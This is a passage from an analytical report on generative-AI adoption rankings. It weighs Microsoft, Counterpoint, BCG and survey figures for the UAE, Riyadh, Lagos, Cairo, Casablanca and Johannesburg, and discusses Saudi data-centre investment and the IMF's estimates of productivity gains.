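The adjustments can change the estimate substantially. In a simplified, invented example, Microsoft detects 2 million AI users and believes its data cover half of the country's devices. It would estimate 4 million users, or 50% of a working-age population of 8 million. If its data really covered 60% of devices, the correct estimate would be 3.3 million users, or 42%.

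The table gives the share of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI. The last column comes from Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), and the others come from Microsoft's report on the first quarter. For the four African countries, the first quarter is the latest period shown.

| Country | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
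| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Saudi Arabia | 23.7% | 26.2% | 29.4% | 31.4% |
| South Africa | 19.3% | 21.1% | 23.1% | – |
| Egypt | 12.5% | 13.4% | 14.8% | – |
| Morocco | 10.5% | 10.9% | 11.7% | – |
| Nigeria | 8.7% | 9.3% | 10.1% | – |

The UAE led Singapore by less than a percentage point in the first half of 2025 and by nine points a year later. Saudi Arabia climbed from 30th to 25th between the first and second quarters of 2026, the largest rise of any country, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Nigeria's figures may be unreliable, because 11 other West African countries, including Ghana and Niger, have the same percentages in all three periods. Microsoft presumably made one estimate for the group.

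Other methods can give very different results. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) contrasts a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month with Microsoft's figure of 8.7%. The survey left out people who are offline, which explains part of the gap. But even if only a third of working-age Kenyans were online, 97.5% of them would be about 32% of all working-age Kenyans. So the survey must have reached unusually keen users, Microsoft must have missed many people, or both. Microsoft may have missed people who use AI on phones that send it little data.

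App downloads also place the UAE near the top for AI use. The technology news site Cybernews compared downloads of the 100 most popular AI apps in 64 countries, adjusted for population. Combs reports that Singapore came first, Chile second and the UAE third, with the United States 28th. Microsoft also put Singapore and the UAE in the top three, but its first-quarter data ranked Chile only 47th. Downloads are an imperfect measure too, since a person can install an app and never open it. An expatriate in the UAE whose app store account is still registered in India may be counted as an Indian user, which would make the UAE's figure too low.

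Both sets of figures are national, while Counterpoint ranks cities. This difference matters less than usual for the UAE, because the emirates of Dubai and Abu Dhabi have about 70% of its people. Even if everyone of working age in the other five emirates used AI, the rate across Dubai and Abu Dhabi would have to be (73.3 − 30) / 70, or about 62%, to produce the national rate of 73.3%. That is only slightly below Singapore's rate, and the actual rate across the two emirates is almost certainly higher.

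Microsoft has invested in G42, trains Emirati teachers and sells software to the government, so it is not a neutral observer. But it applies one method to every country and publishes the data. An error in the population figures wouldn't easily change the order. If the UAE had 10% more working-age people than Microsoft assumes, its rate would fall to about 67%, still the highest. A larger worry is that someone who asked a chatbot one question in the spring counts as much as a programmer who uses AI all day. The figures also don't measure how far companies and ministries have adopted AI.

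High use doesn't explain Counterpoint's order very well. In the first half of 2025, South Korea's rate of AI use was 25.9% and China's was 15.4%, yet Counterpoint ranked Seoul and Beijing above Dubai. Microsoft's figures may miss many users of Chinese products, and people in capitals probably use AI more than the national average. Even so, a ranking based on use would surely have placed Dubai and Abu Dhabi above Seoul. It might also have put Paris in the top 15 in 2026, since France's rate was close to 50%.

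### Wealth, workforce and central government

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the lead of countries such as the UAE, Singapore and Norway to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use of AI. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on what the leading countries have in common. It doesn't show how many other countries made similar investments and got less from them.

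Wealth must help, because people need phones, fast connections and sometimes paid subscriptions to use AI. But it can't be the main reason, since the United States is richer per person than the UAE and has less than half its rate of use. The workforce may matter more. Nearly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, most of them there to work, and many are in their twenties, thirties or forties. Microsoft's measure already leaves out children and people over 64, but age could still raise the UAE's rate because 30-year-olds probably use AI more than 60-year-olds. However, many of these workers are builders, drivers, cleaners and domestic staff, who have less reason to use a chatbot at work. A rate of 73% means either that use has spread well beyond offices or that the estimate is too high.

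Language probably also contributes. Microsoft links recent growth in South Korea and Japan partly to models getting much better at Korean and Japanese. English is a common working language in the UAE and Singapore, so people there could use the best models from the beginning. But most Americans and Britons could too, and their rates were 33% and 43.7%.

Centralised government makes programmes quicker to carry out. A ruler who wants one app for every public service can order dozens of agencies to join it, whereas an American mayor may have to negotiate with a county, a state and an independent school board. Centralised power also lets a government produce many of the initiatives that Counterpoint counts.

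Comparing the UAE with its neighbours helps test these explanations, because they share much of its wealth, reliance on foreign workers and centralised rule. In the first quarter of 2026, the UAE's rate was 70.1%, compared with 41.8% in Qatar, 29.4% in Saudi Arabia, 26.5% in Oman and 21.1% in Kuwait. Kuwait is rich and most of its residents are foreigners, yet its rate was less than a third of the UAE's. Something more specific to the UAE must explain much of the difference, unless Microsoft's adjustments work unusually badly there.

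Public trust in AI may be one reason. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* reports that about 67% of people in the UAE trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States, and credits years of public education, including a national AI summer camp that has run for seven years. Adoption could also be increasing trust, as people who use a chatbot every day may come to trust it.

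State programmes are easy to announce, and the million AI engineers Dubai has promised are in reality students on an introductory course. This weakens Counterpoint's stated reasons more than it weakens the case for high adoption, since announcing a programme doesn't make people use a chatbot. The UAE already had the highest rate of use in Microsoft's data in the first half of 2025, when registration for the prompting course had only just opened and the Teachers Track did not yet exist, so those two programmes can't have caused much of that lead. Older policies might have, such as the 2017 national AI strategy and the long effort to move public services online, but neither Counterpoint nor Microsoft has separated their effect from that of a young, English-speaking workforce.

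## Does AI use in Riyadh lag behind Saudi spending on infrastructure?

The October 2026 reports attributed Riyadh's 36th place to slow adoption. They said Saudi Arabia had invested heavily in AI infrastructure, but people and organisations in its capital had not taken up AI as quickly. The evidence partly supports the claim that use lags behind investment. The share of Saudis who use generative AI is less than half the UAE's, but it is close to the American share, and Saudi companies and ministries do well on most measures of adoption. There is much less evidence that slow adoption lowered Riyadh's rank, because Counterpoint's index hardly measures use and counts infrastructure in a city's favour.

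### Riyadh in the 2025 and 2026 editions

Counterpoint Research's *Singapore named world's top AI city* (2025) lists four cities, including Riyadh, among the fastest-growing in AI. Of the four, only Bengaluru has since entered the public top 15.

Counterpoint has not made Riyadh's 2026 rank public. It must be between 16th and 100th, excluding 37th, which is Busan's rank. No public information shows whether Riyadh rose, though a climb of 11 places, like Bengaluru's, would have taken it to 25th.

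The technology site Tech-ish lists the leading scores for 2025, with Dubai on 76, Abu Dhabi on 63 and Shenzhen, in 14th place, on 58. Riyadh ranked lower, so it scored at most 58, at least 18 points behind Dubai. The gap was probably wider, because scores fell by about 0.6 points per place between ninth and 14th. If they kept falling at that rate, Riyadh had about 45.

Adoption alone is unlikely to explain a gap that size. If Counterpoint weighted eight categories equally in 2025, each could contribute at most 12.5 points. Even if Dubai had scored full marks for adoption and Riyadh zero, other categories would have to account for more than five points of the gap.

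### What is running and what is planned

Counterpoint called Riyadh the seat of a $100-billion AI investment initiative. This probably means Project Transcendence, a Saudi plan that Bloomberg reported in November 2024 would have up to $100 billion in backing. The figure is an ambition. Diaaeddine (2026), in *Saudi Arabia’s data center race*, puts actual investment in data centres at more than 16 billion riyals ($4.26 billion) since 2016, when the country launched its Vision 2030 economic reform plan. That is about 4% of $100 billion, although the larger sum would presumably also pay for chips, start-ups and training.

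Saudi Arabia's installed data centre capacity rose from 68 megawatts in 2021 to around 440 in 2025, or about 60% a year, and the country now has more than 60 working sites. Most of this capacity is probably not specific to AI, since data centres also hold bank records and run government websites. The investment comes to a little under $10 million per megawatt, which is roughly what a data centre costs without AI chips, and the chips can cost several times as much as the building.

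These are national figures, and some of the capacity is far from Riyadh. Google's Saudi cloud region, for example, is in Dammam, on the Gulf coast.

Most of the large AI projects belong to Humain, a company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched in May 2025. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in August 2025 that its first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each. *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* (Majed, 2026), an article for the consultancy Oxford Economics, describes a larger plan by Humain and Nvidia to deploy 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a 500-megawatt project. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment, the 18,000 would draw 36 megawatts, or 7% of the project's total, so they can only be a first instalment.

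Humain also agreed in October 2025 to develop a data centre campus with the operator AirTrunk, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th worldwide in AI sector growth, leads Arab nations*. The first phase should cost about $3 billion, nearly as much as the country had spent on data centres since 2016.

| Project | Size | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All Saudi data centres, 2021 | 68 MW | Running |
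| All Saudi data centres, 2025 | About 440 MW | Running |
| Humain's first sites in Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 MW each | Due to open in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Humain and Nvidia | 500 MW | Planned, starting with 18,000 chips |
| Humain and AirTrunk | First phase about $3 billion | Agreed in October 2025 |
| National AI initiative | Up to $100 billion | Ambition reported in 2024 |

Saudi Arabia also ranks among the top ten countries for private AI investment in the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among world’s top 10 for private AI investment* (2026).

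The October explanation doesn't fit the dates well. Riyadh's 36th place almost certainly comes from the July 2025 edition, when Humain was 11 weeks old and had no data centre of its own. The investment drive took shape mostly after that, so Riyadh's residents could hardly have fallen behind the infrastructure by then.

### How many Saudis use AI?

Saudi Arabia's Communications, Space and Technology Commission found that 45.2% of the country's internet users used AI tools in 2025, more than twice the share of the year before, according to Arab News' *Saudi AI tool adoption more than doubles to 45.2%* (2026). The rate was 55.7% among people in their twenties, 53.4% among those aged 10 to 19, and 14.8% among those aged 60 to 74.

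Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025 was only 26.2%. Nearly everyone in Saudi Arabia is online, so the regulator's decision to count only internet users explains very little of the difference. Age explains some of it, because Microsoft leaves out children under 15, and Saudi teenagers are keen users. Definitions probably matter more, since "AI tools" could include a voice assistant or a photo filter, whereas Microsoft tries to count only generative AI. People also tend to say yes when a survey asks whether they use something fashionable, and Microsoft may miss some people who use AI on their phones.

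The two sources also show different growth rates. The regulator's figure more than doubled in a year, while Microsoft's rose by about a third, from 23.7% in the first half of 2025 to 31.4% in the second quarter of 2026. The periods differ, and growth may have slowed after a burst in 2025, but Microsoft's data show little sign that regular use doubled. Perhaps many Saudis first tried an AI tool in 2025 but did not become regular users.

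Whether 31.4% counts as slow adoption depends on the comparison. It is well under half the UAE's rate, but only 1.6 percentage points below that of the United States. San Francisco came fifth in Counterpoint's index despite the similar US rate.

These figures are all national, and Riyadh is probably above the average because it has universities, ministries, company headquarters and many young professionals. About 22% of the population lives there. If 45% of working-age people in Riyadh used generative AI, the rate in the rest of the country would be (31.4 − 0.22 × 45) / 0.78, or about 28%, which is plausible. For Riyadh to match the UAE's 73.3%, however, the rate in the rest of the country, including Jeddah, Mecca and Dammam, would have to be below 20%. So Riyadh may well be ahead of most large American cities, but it is very unlikely to have caught up with Dubai.

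There is little city-level evidence on AI use. BCG found that residents of cities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia were among the most active users of generative AI. This suggests that Saudis are not reluctant to use it, although high use in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could explain much of the regional finding.

### Companies and ministries

Saudi organisations rank higher for AI adoption than Saudi individuals do. IMD, a Swiss business school, ranked Saudi Arabia fourth of 70 countries for corporate AI adoption in its World Digital and AI Ranking 2026. It also ranked the country fourth for carrying out its national AI strategy and second for awareness of AI-related cybersecurity risks, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators in IMD’s 2026 ranking* (2026). The article comes from the Saudi state news agency, which picks out the good results.

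IMD's rankings generally combine statistics with a survey of executives, who rate conditions in their own country. The survey is probably the source for awareness of a risk, and it may be the source for corporate adoption too. If so, fourth place reflects how Saudi executives see their own companies. An executive in San Francisco, surrounded by firms that build AI, might give local business a lower mark than an executive in Riyadh whose competitors have just bought their first AI systems. Fourth place would then indicate confidence and recent progress more than heavy use.

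Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st in MENA in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2025) reports that Oxford Insights ranked the country ninth of 195 governments for public-sector adoption and seventh for governance. Saudi Arabia ranked first overall in the Middle East and North Africa, ahead of the UAE. But the index assesses governance, infrastructure and institutional readiness, and a ministry can be ready for AI long before most of its staff use it.

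The Global AI Index, a ranking of countries, placed Saudi Arabia fifth for growth in its AI sector. Like Counterpoint's remark about Riyadh, this concerns speed, not size. The commerce ministry's figures have the same limitation. Middle East AI News' *Saudi AI registrations triple; Dubai, Abu Dhabi top smart cities index* gives 19,638 commercial registrations in the AI sector at the end of 2025, up 240% since 2021, which implies about 5,800 in 2021. A registration shows that a business may work in AI, and some may have no product or customers yet.

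### Depth of use and returns

None of these rankings shows whether companies use AI for anything important. PwC's *Saudi Arabia’s AI maturity is rising* comes closer. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 1,217 senior professionals worldwide. Everyone in the Saudi sample was a director or above at an organisation with revenue of more than $100 million, so it leaves out small businesses, junior staff and most of the public. Many of the companies in it probably have their head offices in Riyadh.

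PwC gives its Saudi sample as only 35 people, but several of the published percentages can't come from 35 equally weighted answers. For example, PwC reports 67% for several questions, but 23 out of 35 is 66% and 24 is 69%. The Saudi percentages fit a sample of 45 much better. With either sample size, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 to 17 percentage points.

| PwC's measure | Saudi Arabia | World |
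| --- | --- | --- |
| Large improvement in employee productivity | 60% | 46% |
| Large improvement in customer experience or trust | 67% | 39% |
| Workflows redesigned to include AI | 51% | 32% |
| Scalable cloud platforms with real-time data | 76% | 59% |
| Share of revenue spent on AI | 8% | 6% |
| Time for a pilot to produce value | 7 months | 6 months |
| Return on AI spending | 30% | 37% |

The lead in productivity could be chance, since it amounts to about five or six people. The lead in customer experience is larger and less likely to be chance. Saudi respondents were also less likely to say that they used AI mainly for drafting (7% against 15%) and more likely to use systems that analyse, predict and recommend (47% against 36%). These answers do not suggest that large Saudi companies have expensive computers but no use for them.

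Saudi respondents reported larger operational gains than their peers but a lower return on their spending. PwC says that faster decisions and better service take time to turn into profit, and that companies have not yet learned to measure the value they get. That is reasonable, since a new system often costs most in its first year. But people may also be more generous when they describe an improvement in words than when they have to put a percentage on it. If so, the reported gains are too high and the lower return is more accurate. A survey of 35 or 45 people is too small to settle this, and PwC has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells advice on the problem.

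PwC compared the Saudi respondents with its "AI leaders", the fifth of organisations with the best financial results from AI. Only 27% of the Saudi respondents had AI components they could reuse across the organisation, compared with 51% of the leaders, and 22% had cleaned up their old computer systems, compared with 40%. A bank that builds each AI tool from scratch will spend more for every result, so it can adopt AI enthusiastically and still get a poor return.

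Consultants were making this argument in public shortly before the October reports. *Saudi Arabia’s AI race shifts from adoption to returns* (Hussain, 2026) quotes Deloitte partner Aditi Nitin, who said that Saudi organisations had to move past experiments and build the ability to use AI at scale, and PwC partner Ahmad Abu Hantash, who said that the next challenge was to turn operational gains into measurable results. Returns that lag behind deployment are a different problem from use that lags behind infrastructure, though someone could easily have shortened these remarks to "adoption is lagging". The evidence for weak returns is somewhat better than the evidence for lagging use.

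### Should use keep pace with megawatts?

Data centres and local AI use won't necessarily grow together, because a resident of Riyadh can use a chatbot that runs in Europe or the United States. Ordinary use also needs little power. Microsoft's rate implies about 8 million Saudi users of working age. If each sent 20 text prompts a day at 0.3 watt-hours per prompt, which is close to the averages that OpenAI and Google gave in 2025, they would need about 2 megawatts of continuous power. AI agents that work for hours and programs that generate video use far more, but even fifty times as much would be 100 megawatts, less than a quarter of the capacity already running in 2025.

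A 500-megawatt AI campus therefore makes more sense as an export business than as a service for Saudi chatbot users alone. Majed puts industrial electricity in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi at $0.05 to $0.07 per kilowatt-hour, a fifth to a seventh of the British price. At $0.06, a campus that drew 500 megawatts all year would pay about $260 million for power, compared with nearly $1.6 billion at six times that price. Land is also cheap. A company that trains models for customers in several countries has good reason to do it there, regardless of how many people in Riyadh use them.

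Majed also describes obstacles. The Gulf depends on imported chips that the United States can restrict, cooling needs water in a region that has to desalinate it, and sovereign wealth funds have many other projects to pay for. These obstacles could leave Saudi Arabia with costly, underused data centres. The investment would then have failed for lack of customers or chips, which would have little to do with how Riyadh's residents use AI.

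### Other reasons for a low rank

Counterpoint gives credit for data centres, so a city that spent heavily on them but used little AI should rank higher than its AI use alone would justify. Riyadh's low rank suggests that it had too little of something Counterpoint counts.

University output is a plausible explanation, because Saudi Arabia's best-known technical universities are not in the capital. TahawulTech reports that King Abdullah University of Science and Technology entered the world's top 150 for producing AI talent, the highest rank in the Middle East, but its campus is on the Red Sea coast. King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals is in Dhahran, near Dammam. Riyadh has King Saud University, which is large and publishes a lot, but the city has no close equivalent of MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, which has more than 700 students.

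Start-ups are a weaker explanation, at least for the gap with Dubai. Riyadh ranked 92nd among the world's innovation clusters in the Global Innovation Index 2026, with 419 venture capital deals and 162 international patent applications, according to الاقتصادية's *الرياض ضمن أفضل 100 تجمع ابتكاري على مستوى العالم* (2026). It was the only Gulf city in the top 100, so Dubai and Abu Dhabi did worse or did not qualify. The ranking covers all kinds of technology, so Dubai may still be stronger in AI. But a general lack of innovation can't explain why Riyadh came 32 places below Dubai, though it might help explain why Riyadh trailed cities in China, Europe and North America.

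Counterpoint's way of assigning projects to cities may matter most. Dubai and Abu Dhabi are emirates with their own governments, budgets and AI programmes, and Singapore is a country as well as a city. In Saudi Arabia, national bodies such as the Saudi Data and AI Authority do much of the work. The authority's academy has trained over a million Saudis in data and AI skills, according to Arab News, citing the state news agency. Einstein praised Dubai for a plan to train a million people, but an analyst could reasonably decide that a nationwide Saudi programme doesn't count as Riyadh's. Riyadh has projects of its own, including an open data portal and the Smart Riyadh Operations Center, but it may have fewer than the other cities, or Counterpoint's analysts may have found fewer.

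Riyadh's 2026 rank, which is unpublished, would help to decide between these explanations. If the 2025 edition was compiled too early to include Humain and the construction that followed, Riyadh should have risen a long way by November 2026. If Counterpoint doesn't credit national programmes to any city, Riyadh could still be near 36th place, even with far more data centres and many more people using AI.

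## Are African cities among the world's leading users of AI?

Reports in October 2026 that African cities are among the world's high adopters of AI are based on BCG's finding that residents of Lagos, Cairo, Casablanca and Johannesburg use generative AI often and feel optimistic about it. This is probably true of many residents who are online. It is much less clear whether it is true of whole cities, because BCG hasn't published whom it surveyed or what it asked, and around half of Nigerians don't use the internet. The evidence is strongest for Casablanca, because it is in BCG's top ten for adoption and nearly all Moroccans are online.

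### How BCG built its index

For the index, published on 27 July 2026, BCG chose 61 cities in 39 countries based on their economic output and what it calls their relevance as intelligent cities. Only four are in Africa, so the index can't be used to judge Nairobi, Accra or Kigali.

BCG assesses how cities use technology to serve residents and businesses, and AI is only part of that. It scores each city on 35 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and five weighted domains.

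| Domain | Weight | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes | 25% | Quality of life, economic opportunity, benefits residents get from technology |
| Strategy | 10% | Whether the city has an official plan, and how specific it is |
| Adoption | 25% | Generative AI, government portals, city apps, number of technology projects in use |
| Ways of working | 15% | A dedicated government unit, partnerships with companies |
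| Enablers | 25% | Data systems, infrastructure, start-up funding, technology graduates |

Generative AI is one of four dimensions within adoption. BCG doesn't publish the weights inside a domain, but if the four count equally, generative AI can contribute at most 6.25 points out of 100. Those points cover both how much residents use it and how they feel about it, so even heavy use by every resident would add very little to a city's overall score.

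The same study could therefore put the four cities near the top for enthusiasm and at the bottom overall. Johannesburg came 58th with 47 points, Casablanca 59th with 46, Cairo 60th with 43 and Lagos last with 34. Together with Budapest, they make up the lowest maturity tier, "developing". Lagos is nine points behind Cairo, which is probably more than a city can get from the whole generative AI dimension.

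### What BCG found in the four cities

BCG charted all 61 cities by how much their residents use generative AI and how positively they see its future impact, then divided the cities into four groups, from "reserved observers" to "AI enthusiasts". All four African cities are among the enthusiasts, according to *African cities rank among world's most enthusiastic AI adopters* (Gibson, 2026), an article on the South African technology site IT-Online. Osaka has the lowest levels of both use and optimism, according to BCG's Japanese press release, *世界の「デジタル先進都市」ランキングを発表、東京 35 位、大阪は 56 位* (2026).

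The axes run from "low" to "high" without numbers, and BCG gives no use or optimism score for any of the four cities. The chart therefore doesn't show whether the typical respondent in Lagos uses AI every day or twice a month, or how far Lagos is ahead of Osaka.

Casablanca also did well in the adoption domain. It is fifth in BCG's list of the ten best cities, which seems to be in rank order with Dubai first. Gibson writes that the city "achieved a top ranking in AI adoption and smart city app usage", which is fair if "top" means top ten, but a reader could easily take it to mean first. Casablanca's total score was only 46, so it must have done badly in other domains. For example, if its adoption score was 80, its weighted average across the other four domains was about 35.

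Lagos, Cairo and Johannesburg are not in the adoption top ten, even though their residents are also enthusiastic about AI. AI use alone therefore probably doesn't explain why Casablanca ranks above them. Given Gibson's remark, city apps are a plausible reason, and these can include apps that don't use AI, such as one for paying a water bill.

Gibson's article appeared on 18 September 2026, four weeks before the This Day story that allAfrica carried. The two share several passages that are in neither BCG's full report nor its main press release, including the line about Casablanca, so both probably drew on a version that BCG wrote for African media. At some point "enthusiasts" became "adopters", but BCG uses "leading AI adopters" for cities with many AI-enabled services and above-average outcomes for residents. The four African cities probably don't qualify as a group, since Gibson reports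 that city governments across the continent run only a limited number of AI services.

### Who answered the survey?

BCG says it surveyed residents, but its report doesn't give the sample size, the recruitment method, the question wording or whether the survey was done online, by telephone or in person. Asking "How often do you use generative AI?" could produce a very different ranking from asking "Have you ever tried ChatGPT?", and nobody outside BCG can tell which is closer to what it asked.

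The survey may have been similar in scale to the one for another BCG index, *Cities of Choice 4.0*, which covered 24,000 residents of 80 cities, or 300 per city on average. The two indexes share four categories of outcome (livability, economic opportunity, social capital and engagement with government), so they may share some data, though BCG hasn't said so. A random sample of 300 has a margin of error of nearly six points, so it could distinguish an enthusiastic city from a reluctant one but could not rank the enthusiastic cities.

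Coverage is a more serious problem than sample size. Most international surveys of AI use are online because online surveys are cheap. They can reach nearly everyone in Osaka or London, but in Lagos they can reach only people with internet access, who are likely to be younger, richer and better educated than their neighbours. A larger online sample doesn't fix this, because everyone it adds also has internet access. If BCG surveyed online, it compared most of Osaka's population with only the connected residents of Lagos.

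The bias should differ greatly among the four countries. *Africans are increasingly online* (Sunderland, Torsu and Asunka, 2026), a paper for the African polling network Afrobarometer, reports that internet use ranges from 92% of the population in Morocco to less than 15% in Burundi and Chad. Nigeria's rate was 41.2% in 2024, according to Wikipedia's *List of countries by number of Internet users*. allAfrica's *Nigeria Internet Penetration Reaches 53% As Telcos Expand Networks* gives the Nigerian regulator's figure for January 2026, but that figure probably counts subscriptions, so a person with two SIM cards may be counted twice. Egypt and South Africa fall between Nigeria and Morocco, with more than two-thirds of people online in each.

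Regional averages are a poor substitute for these figures. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gives the share of people online as 36% in Africa and 70% in the Arab States. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, counts Egypt and Morocco among the Arab States, so its African average doesn't include Cairo or Casablanca.

### Correcting for people who are offline

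For Google, the polling firm Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries, including Nigeria and South Africa, in September and October 2025. The results give an idea of how much the offline population matters, which an online survey leaves out. In Nigeria, 88% of respondents had used an AI chatbot, compared with a global average of 62% (Tech Digest, *Nigeria emerging as global leader in AI adoption*). In South Africa, 70% had used one (Malinga, 2026, *AI use in SA surges across learning, work, life decisions*).

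As with the Kenyan survey, a rough correction is to multiply the result by the share of people online. Nigeria's corrected share is 0.412 × 88%, or about 36%, rising to 47% with the regulator's higher figure. About 94% of people in high-income countries are online, so a rich country with the average survey result of 62% would have a corrected share of 0.94 × 62%, or about 58%. The correction therefore turns Nigeria's 26-point lead over such a country into a gap of at least 11 points in the other direction.

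Even 36% may be too high, because online panel members are not typical internet users. Ipsos drew its Nigerian and South African samples from volunteer panels and through "river" sampling, which recruits people while they browse. It then weighted the answers by gender, age, region and, where it could, education. Weighting can correct for a shortage of women or older people in the sample, but not for a shortage of people who go online once a week to check messages, if participants are much keener on technology than others of the same age and schooling.

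In one extreme example, 79% of respondents to Africa.com's survey *How Africans Are Embracing AI* had used ChatGPT, but 94% of them held a degree.

South Africa offers a more direct test because it also has a nationally representative survey of social attitudes. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) used the survey's 2024/25 round. About one in three of the more than 3,000 people interviewed had never heard of AI, according to The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025). It is hard to see how 70% of the country could then have used an AI chatbot within the following year or so. A few people may use one without calling it AI, and awareness has surely grown, but the 70% must come from a group much keener on AI than South Africans in general.

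Telephone surveys are a reasonable compromise, because many more Africans have a basic phone than use the internet. The United Nations Development Programme reached about 1,000 people by telephone in each of Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, according to its *2025 AI Survey Methodology*. BCG could do the same in its next edition, or at least publish the share of each city's residents that its method can reach.

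### Why a city can differ from its country

These corrections use national figures, but BCG ranked cities. The difference matters more here than it did for the UAE, where most people live in the emirates of two cities. ITU's *Facts and Figures* notes that the gap in internet use between urban and rural areas remains wide in regions where few people are online, so Lagos is surely better connected than Nigeria as a whole. If Ipsos's 88% held for internet users in Lagos, the city would match the average rich country's 58% with only about two-thirds of its people online, which is quite possible.

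Microsoft's much lower estimates, which put generative AI use at about one in ten working-age Nigerians, don't rule it out either. Lagos has roughly 7% of Nigeria's people. For the city to match the US rate of 31.3% in early 2026, the rate in the rest of the country would have to be 8.5%, which is plausible. Cairo could match the US rate too. But Greater Cairo has about a fifth of Egypt's population, so for it to equal the UAE's 70.1%, the rate in the rest of Egypt would have to be about 1%. The national data are therefore consistent with Cairo being an active city by world standards, but not with it rivaling Dubai.

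Morocco has the best internet access of the four countries, yet Microsoft's estimate for it, 11.7%, is lower than for Egypt or South Africa. Leaving out people who are offline can't explain why BCG rates Casablanca so highly and Microsoft rates Morocco so low. Casablanca may be very different from the rest of Morocco, Microsoft may miss a lot of phone use, or people in Casablanca may use city apps heavily and chatbots less.

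Age explains some of the enthusiasm. Over half the people in Cairo, Casablanca and Lagos are under 35, according to Gibson, and BCG found that younger cities were more enthusiastic about generative AI. If 60% of younger adults and 30% of older ones used AI in every city, the overall rate would be 48% in a city where 60% of adults are young and 39% in one where 30% are.

Young Africans also go online somewhat more often. Afrobarometer's *Africans are increasingly online* (2026), a news release on a telephone survey, reports that in seven African countries 87% of internet users aged 18 to 35 were regular users, compared with 74% to 83% in older groups. Leaving out offline residents is a measurement error, but Lagos's young population is real and its use counts. The city's government just can't take much credit for that use.

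### The "virtuous circle"

BCG infers from its chart that residents who have good experiences with AI grow more confident in it, which gives city leaders an opening to offer more AI services. In its view, the value of those services makes residents more optimistic, and the cycle repeats.

The evidence for this is a correlation across cities between residents' AI use and their optimism. Use could cause optimism, but optimistic people are also more willing to try AI, and a young population could produce both. Need could also produce both, because where good teachers and doctors are scarce, people have more reason to ask a chatbot for help and to hope that it will improve their lives. Survey habits may contribute as well, since people in some countries choose the top of a scale more readily than people in others, whatever the question, and that alone would raise a city's scores on both measures.

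The link does seem to exist among people in the same country, where national differences in how people answer surveys can't explain it. In the Google survey, 80% of Nigerian respondents were excited about AI, and the share rose to 90% among frequent users, according to Vanguard, a Lagos newspaper. If half of the respondents were frequent users, 70% of the other half would be excited. But people rarely keep using a tool they dislike, so some of that gap would appear even if using AI didn't change anyone's opinion of it.

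A better test would follow the same residents for a year and compare those who started using AI with those who didn't. BCG has published only one edition so far, so it could not have done this.

The claim that residents' optimism leads to better public services has the least support, and the African cities don't fit it well. Their residents are already enthusiastic, but their governments run few AI services. A student in Johannesburg who likes ChatGPT is using an American company's product, and it isn't obvious why that should help the city to put AI into its clinics. BCG concedes that adoption is "often capped" where a city lacks the infrastructure, money or organisation to expand it. In *AI readiness fails to guarantee city delivery*, Andrews (2026) interviewed Akram Awad, one of the index's authors, for Cities Today. Awad said that some cities which had invested heavily in technology would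 probably need a few more years to see real social and economic results.

### Can services come before infrastructure?

BCG also argues that cities can start improving services with AI before they have first-rate infrastructure or plentiful funding. Gibson says that for the African cities, this means working with local technology firms on small services that meet residents' most immediate needs.

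BCG supports the argument with a second chart, which compares the number of AI-enabled services in each city with its outcomes score. The two are only loosely related, since some cities have good outcomes with few AI services and others have below-average outcomes despite having many. Even a close relationship wouldn't prove that one led to the other, because rich cities can afford both AI and good hospitals. The outcomes score also includes the benefits that residents get from technology, so part of the relationship may come from how the score is defined.

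*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), provides better evidence, though its main message is less encouraging. It collects examples of AI projects that work with basic phones and poor connections and did not have to wait for a world-class data centre. Farmers who got AI advice by text message had crop yields 16.6% higher than a matched group, and farm incomes 23% higher. In Kenya, clinics that used an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors over nearly 40,000 patient visits. In Nigerian secondary schools, a six-week course with a chatbot tutor produced gains equal to roughly two years of ordinary schooling, a figure that may be so high partly because pupils there usually learn little in a year.

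The paper's estimate for the whole economy of sub-Saharan Africa is much smaller. It covers Nigeria and South Africa but not Egypt or Morocco. For each sector, Schindler and colleagues multiply three numbers: the share of work that AI can affect, the share of firms or workers that adopt it, and the saving where they do. They weight each result by the sector's size and add them up:

productivity gain = sum over sectors of (size × exposure × adoption × saving)

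In an invented example, AI can affect 20% of the work in a sector, 10% of firms adopt it, and they save 30% on that work. The sector gains 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.6%. If the sector makes up a third of the economy, this gain adds 0.2% to national productivity. Because the terms are multiplied, one low number keeps the result low.

| Scenario for sub-Saharan Africa | Effect on productivity over ten years |
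| --- | --- |
| Current conditions | 0.2% |
| Faster adoption | adds 0.8 points |
| AI raises productivity in farming | adds 0.8 points |
| AI reaches other sectors it now barely affects | adds 0.3 points |
| All of these together | 2.1% |

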